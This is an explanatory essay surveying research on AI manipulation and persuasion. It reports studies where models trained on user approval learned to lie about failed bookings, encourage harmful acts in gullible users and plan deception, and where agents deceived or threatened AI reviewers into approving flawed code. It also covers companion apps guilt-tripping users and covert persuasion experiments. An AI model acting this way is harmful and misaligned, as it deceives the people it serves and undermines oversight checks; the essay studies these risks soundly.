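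Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far the process can go. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on approval from users played by other language models. They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
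- **Booking.** The user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

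These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also developed them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice conversations are unrealistic because the simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which could lead them to give higher ratings afterwards.

Most real users also seem unlikely to approve of such encouragement in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the training, this time describing only 2% of users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

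Some invented approval rates show why such a small minority is enough.

| What the model does | Approval from the gullible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the gullible users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting the gullible users gains only 1.2 points over honesty, but training that maximises approval still favours it. The targeting is also easy to miss, because an inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a gullible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gullible users.

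Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. That is harder to detect, because "Are you sure you want to visit New York in this weather?" could be honest advice.

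The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, and it often included plans to deceive the user. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, this looks like intent. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so Williams and colleagues were reluctant to draw a firm conclusion.

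The study's main limitation is that all its users were simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic, meaning flattering and quick to agree, than the real people they talked with, but that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply. Simulated users may therefore be unusually easy to win over, which matters most for the booking and advice conversations, where they also wrote follow-up messages. Manipulation remains a danger even if only a few real users are exploitable, but we cannot infer from the simulation how many would reward it.

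El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended the idea from pleasing a single user to competing for an audience. They trained models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, and found that the more successful models also produced more deceptive content. Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

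### When the system can change what people want

In the cases so far, the judge approved answers from the model that he would have rejected if he had understood them better. A system that can change what people want raises a further problem, because their approval may then be sincere and fully informed.

Suppose a woman enjoys documentaries more than short comic clips. Her video service can keep recommending documentaries, or it can spend a year getting her used to clips until she finds documentaries slow. The two possible later versions of her would rate an evening's viewing out of 10 as follows:

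| | The self who still prefers documentaries | The self who has come to prefer clips |
|---|---|---|
| An evening of documentaries | 6 | 2 |
| An evening of clips | 4 | 9 |

If the service leaves her tastes alone and shows her documentaries, she rates her evening 6. If it changes her tastes and shows her clips, she rates it 9. A service trained to maximise her later satisfaction will therefore change her tastes. By her present standards, evenings spent on clips are worth only 4, but she will no longer hold those standards when she is asked to rate them.

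Each later self approves of how she turned out, so we cannot use her approval to judge whether the service should have changed her. The parents in Harman's example were in a similar position when they expected to be glad whichever choice they made about their baby's implant. We also cannot simply rely on the woman's present tastes. Suppose the numbers stay the same but the service introduces her to opera instead of clips. Many people would be glad to acquire a love of opera that way, but a rule that protected her present tastes would forbid it.

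Carroll and other colleagues formalized this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They showed that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and found that each either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

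A partial solution is to ask people what they want to want. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Facebook could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and that a platform could ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The woman might say beforehand that she would love to learn about opera but would hate to lose her patience for documentaries. Her answer would distinguish the two changes better than her ratings do. But a platform that earns money from clips has little reason to ask, and people cannot say in advance whether they want interests they have never imagined having.

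### Should an AI manipulate us to prevent regret?

Participants in an online discussion of AI considered a system that knows for certain we will regret a decision and could manipulate us into making the one we will later wish we had made. One participant concluded that the manipulation would be in our best interest. Another replied that a system able to predict our regret so well ought to be able to explain it to us. The first answered that we might understand the explanation and still not be moved by it, so the system would have to bring our emotions into line with the facts.

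An AI system can make us feel the force of a fact without manipulating us. It could give a vivid example, like the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. It could also tell us that it predicts we will regret the decision. If its predictions have always been right, that is an excellent reason to reconsider, and if we still go ahead, we have made an informed choice. Even if the system is right about our interests, we may be entitled to decide for ourselves, as the student was when her teacher manipulated her into taking a useful class.

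The argument has a more serious problem when the system can change what we want. The woman who has come to prefer clips will wish she had started watching them sooner. The service will then have led her to the choice she later wishes she had made, but only because it changed her. The argument would therefore justify almost any manipulation thorough enough to change its target's values.

The same participant claimed that anyone who can predict our reactions cannot help manipulating us, since even presenting a conclusion as slides rather than plain text changes our response in a foreseeable way. This resembles the argument that framing is always acceptable because it is unavoidable, and the reply, as in Jones's case, is that foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. An AI system may foresee how slides will affect us and still use them because they make the evidence clearer.

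### Can anyone specify manipulation for a machine?

That answer assumes that we can tell clear explanation from manipulation. Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can define the difference without also defining a large part of human values. An honest expert explaining something complicated leaves out details and stresses whatever will help the listener. A skilful manipulator does the same, and may say nothing false. The difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But to judge that, we would have to say which facts matter most to her, which depends on what is worth caring about. We would also be training the system to produce a particular state of mind in her, which is what worried us about manipulation.

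Teachers can test whether students understand long division without solving ethics. But some religious parents regard parts of an ordinary school curriculum as indoctrination, and no test of understanding will settle that disagreement.

Better understanding is not enough to protect a person from manipulation. Suppose a saver expects fund A to return 4% a year and fund B to return 6%, so she invests in B. The true figures are 2% for A and 3% for B. An adviser who earns commission on A proves to her that B will return only 3%. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she still expects 4% from A, so she moves her money to the worse fund.

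These examples rule out simple definitions but not every definition. The researchers who raise the doubt also accept that developers can forbid the most extreme practices, and that a system whose values are close to ours has less reason to manipulate us. An alternative to listing every kind of manipulation is to list the kinds of explanation that a system may use. In the adviser's case, it would be enough to require him to give the same information about both funds.

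A more radical argument holds that people's goals are too unsettled for the distinction between advice and manipulation to be precise. Most of us do not know exactly what we want from the distant future, and we work it out partly through conversations that change us. According to this argument, when we call an influence manipulation, we imagine that the act came from the manipulator's free will rather than the target's. But every decision has earlier causes, including the target's upbringing, mood and surroundings. The better a system can predict those causes, the less sense it can make of leaving a person to decide for herself. People also tend to call influence "advice" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. A powerful system with a rule against manipulation might therefore gradually change what people value while classifying everything it did as good advice.

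We want an AI that explains a new scientific result to notice when we have misunderstood it and to try again, so making the system indifferent to what we end up believing would not be enough to solve the problem of manipulation. Comparing our values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing doesn't solve it either, because accurate information can also change what people want.

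One reply is that few of the philosophical accounts of manipulation require a decision to be free of earlier causes. Good evidence may have caused the heart patient's decision just as surely as a lie would have. On Noggle's or Renzo's account, the test is whether the influence caused a mistake or interfered with his response to reasons. This test works well when the manipulator gives someone false beliefs about how to get what she already wants. It works less well when the influence changes her most basic values, because it may then be unclear which of her attitudes are mistakes. The argument is therefore a serious objection to relying on a definition of manipulation to restrain a system far more capable than we are, but a much weaker one to telling today's chatbots not to lie about a booking.

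### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and treated by the company as the final authority, defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". On its own, this definition has the weakness that Gorin found in similar ones, since many manipulators depend on their targets' reasoning. But the constitution also lists legitimate means: evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and a separate rule against deception covers selective emphasis and misleading statements that are technically true.

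The constitution also offers a rough test: trying to influence someone in a way that Claude "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects would upset the person if they found out, is a warning sign of manipulation. A model that tried to hide a failed booking by talking the user out of the trip should fail both parts. The test is more likely to miss open manipulation, since Janice's father hid nothing from her and she might not have been upset to learn what she already knew.

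The part about comfort also depends on the model's own judgement, which training can distort. The model that Williams and colleagues trained produced reasoning in which its harmful advice was good for the user, and such a model might be comfortable sharing that reasoning. Asking whether the person would be upset is a better check if we mean the person as they were before the influence, since someone whose tastes a video service has already changed may not mind.

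When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it said that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". That phrase concerns the influencer's purpose, so it clearly covers a chatbot that secretly promotes a political party, but less clearly covers one that flatters a user only because training rewarded flattery.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values, including human agency and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This standard concerns the effect on the person, whereas Anthropic's definition mainly concerns the means of influence.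 A chatbot that gives honest answers but leaves its users unable to decide anything without it could therefore fail OpenAI's standard, though Anthropic has a separate rule about encouraging independent thinking. The value of honesty requires models to be truthful about what they do, which would rule out lying about an attempt to influence someone but is a weaker requirement than being willing to disclose the attempt without being asked.

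In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they do not show what a model should do in difficult cases. Tonya's case would be a useful addition. Suppose she asks a chatbot to do whatever it takes to stop her going back to her abusive partner, and a week later she says she is going. Anthropic's constitution would normally forbid the chatbot to exaggerate what her friends will think. But it defines deception as creating false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and it allows Claude to say false things when a user has asked it to lie to them. A worked example could show whether her request a week earlier still counts as consent.

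## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation by AI

Experiments can show whether a model influences people in the way its developer's rules say it should. Researchers measure a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, and its efficacy, which is how far its influence changes what people believe or do. A chatbot might often flatter and frighten people without changing anyone's mind, or it might change many minds with good evidence. Most of the large experiments measure only efficacy, so they count a person as influenced whether the model gave her sound reasons or tricked her.

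### Chatbots against expert persuaders

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence did more to persuade people than tailoring the arguments to the individual or using a larger model. But the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

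Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including competitive debaters. Each participant rated her agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose which issues everyone would argue about. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

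| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, partly spent practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
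| AI systems | A prompt to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced 294 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

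These results make it hard to say whether the AI used rational persuasion, which offers reasons that the target can assess. Few people could assess 37 claims in 14 minutes. Some of the 13-point shift presumably came from good information, and some may have come from false claims or the sheer number of claims, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. Professional fundraisers and an AI system each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected for seven years. The fundraisers raised 6.6p more per person than a control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3p more.

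The effects faded, however. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they offered its participants a new chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

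### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid all these participants to talk to a persuader, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They recruited registered voters from three American states, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began.

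The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, participants in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

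The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On one survey question, treated as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the covert arguments' effect on the full three-question scale was just large enough to detect.

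The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. This lack of exposure explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. Among people who encountered the argument at least once because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words in a conversation compared with 212 in the open debate.

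In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, after secretly instructing it to present social media favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject at length, so secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

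By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, the chatbot's secret instructions would make this manipulation if people could not easily have become aware of them, even if its arguments were good. Participants with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment covered one issue on which few Americans have firm views, and Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive one. On the other hand, the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and would have many more opportunities to use it over several years.

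### Advisers with hidden aims

People go to a shopping assistant for advice about what to buy, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive after the study. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. The last column of the table below shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

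| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

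We can apply the reasoning that Luguri and Strahilevitz used for dark patterns. At least about 56% [(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2] of the people who chose a sponsored book from the persuading chatbot would have chosen a different book if the chatbot had listed the sponsored books first without trying to persuade them.

The chatbots rarely made things up outright. They praised the sponsored books, but the technique most closely associated with success was raising doubts about the other books, and the second was describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way. This resembles advice from someone who says only true things but leaves out what would help the alternatives. It fits the definitions of manipulation based on trickery better than those based on pressure.

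*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people made decisions about money and emotional problems, such as resolving a conflict, with one of three AI advisers. One adviser tried to benefit the user, one had a hidden aim, and one had a hidden aim and established psychological tactics for achieving it. The advisers with hidden aims significantly affected people's decisions and preferences, and the one without the tactics could be just as effective as the one with them. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest advantage from the tactics.

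### Do manipulative techniques work?

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* examined manipulative techniques on a much larger scale, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for herself, which they think manipulation causes even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what she believes or does and the change is bad for her. They used propensity as a rough measure of process harm and efficacy as a rough measure of outcome harm.

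Each participant considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. She gave her opinion, learned more, and gave it again. She could then act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of her bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn more in one of three ways:

- with explicit steering: Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side and had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques
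- with non-explicit steering: the same model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions were not to deceive anyone or invent facts
- without AI: people turned over cards containing arguments that favoured one side

The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Committed to an action in principle | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
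| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No difference |
| Finance | Explicit steering did best, then non-explicit steering, then the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No difference | Both AI conditions beat the cards |
| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Explicit steering did best | No difference | No difference |

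The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. But all the effects were measured against the cards, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so results from one country are a poor guide to results in another.

To measure propensity, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But people in the two groups were about equally likely to change their views on the policy or act on them.

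Success also varied with the cues the model used. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. It is unclear which explanation is right because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random.

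The list of eight cues may also have missed whatever influenced participants. Every participant received one-sided information, but selective emphasis was not on the list. A model that used none of the eight cues but left out the best arguments for the other side would score zero for propensity, though many philosophers would call it manipulative.

The measure of efficacy also counts people whom the model convinced with good arguments, and it does not show that a change of mind was bad for anyone. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they used small sums and invented products.

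Tests with simulated users can produce very different results. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each held 1,000 conversations with a user played by GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o then rated the models' manipulation and the user's resistance. Resistance fell sharply as manipulation rose (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly associated with giving in. The same judge gave both ratings, which could exaggerate the connection. Simulated users may also be easier to win over than real people, as PRISM-X suggests. The results are therefore useful for comparing how models behave, but they are weak evidence of what manipulation does to people.

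In Google DeepMind's experiments, researchers gave the model its hidden goal, but companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, can behave manipulatively without such an instruction. For the first study in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT chat briefly with six of these apps and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some hinted that the user would miss something, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

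These tactics resemble Janice's father's guilt trip more than a hidden slant, because the user can see that the app is pressuring her to stay. This part of the research measures only the apps' propensity to use such tactics, since no real person was trying to leave.

### Regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to look for harm in ordinary use. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team used software to summarise the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. They regarded a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she does afterwards, they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment.

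Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send these messages almost unchanged.

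In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern would make training on approval dangerous, and it was found in real people, whereas Williams and colleagues studied simulated users. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer.

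Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These statements are more informative than a complaint that a message had failed to win someone back, because they concern how the message came about. But the researchers could observe regret only if the user returned to the conversation and expressed it. They would have missed anyone who regretted a message and stopped using Claude, as well as anyone who was quietly pleased with the result. The statements are evidence that the problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

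They also do not show that Claude manipulated anyone. Many of these users had asked for a script and received one. A person can give up too much of a decision to an adviser who is not trying to take it from her. Under Klenk's account, however, the adviser might still be manipulative if they did not care whether their help revealed good reasons. People who had come to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement might feel no regret, because they would still think the theory was true.

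### AI agents influencing one another

Companies have begun to use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, to check the work of other agents. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether an agent could talk its checker into approving something it should reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. They defined three methods:

- persuasion: giving the target information, arguments or framings that make the requested action its preferred one
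- deception: giving it false information, so that it unknowingly acts on a mistake
- coercion: threatening and imposing costs, so that it complies to avoid them

Their category of persuasion includes social pressure, so it is broader than rational persuasion. Some of what they call persuasion would therefore count as manipulation if one person did it to another.

Across three kinds of review, telling an agent to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' skill, because agents with such instructions could keep trying after a rejection, while conversations without them ended at the checker's first decision. The agents were told to use these tactics, so the experiment measures what they can do rather than what they tend to do.

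Most models that attempted coercion made explicit threats, sometimes to harm a named person. The checker never gave a threat as its reason for approving. On Nozick's account, one party coerces another only if the other complies partly to avoid the threatened consequence. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so it is hard to tell whether these attempts succeeded as coercion, even when the checker approved.

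Agents also influenced others of equal standing. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, deception reliably got the deceiver a better slot. With persuasion and coercion, more negotiations collapsed, which largely cancelled out the gains. When two agents worked together on AI safety research, an agent instructed to persuade made its partner switch to an unproductive line of research about 21 percentage points more often.

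### Warnings, debriefings and second thoughts

Warnings reduce some kinds of AI influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it intended to persuade them. About 15% of those who were told this openly disagreed with the chatbot at some point, twice the share among people who were told only that it was an AI.

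More detailed warnings can have a large effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw warnings that labelled the chatbot's manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for everyone else.

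The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had no significant effect, perhaps because they told people which books were promoted but not how the chatbot was steering them. Explanations of the steering would be hard to offer in a real product, because the researchers took theirs from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. They also did not test the warnings on an honest chatbot, so we do not know whether the warnings would make people reject good advice too.

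A warning helps people resist influence while it is happening. Experiments with warnings don't show whether people whose minds have already changed would reject the change if they learned how it came about. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Halfway through the session, researchers revealed that a chatbot had been secretly adapting to participants' bodily signals. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes shifted about as much in the second half as in the first. Because everyone was told at the same point, tiredness or practice could also have affected the ratings.

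At the end of the experiment with the labelled replies, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked again how likely they were to act on the advice. Among people who had seen no labels, the average intention fell from 4.2 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not ask people to rate the belief itself again, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point shift remained.

Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider a real choice. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the study was about, and offered the same choice again. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

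Most people who had kept their book therefore stood by that choice after learning the influencer's aim. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But many readers may have been like Thomas, the patient who would be content with either decision, and would have been equally happy with a different book. The second choice could not test this, because the alternative was a dollar rather than another book. It also provides little evidence about the two-thirds who had already taken the money.

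The large persuasion experiments did not include this kind of question. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a change in opinion remained months later, but not whether people objected to how their opinions had been changed. Google DeepMind finished measuring participants' opinions, then explained its experiments to them with a video and checked that they had understood. It could have asked for their opinions again after that.

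Such a test would also need to debrief people who received no manipulative advice, because learning that a study is about manipulation may make anyone suspicious. In the bookshop, the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points even when the chatbot described every book neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first. Less than 2 points of the 5-point fall can therefore be attributed to the persuasion itself.
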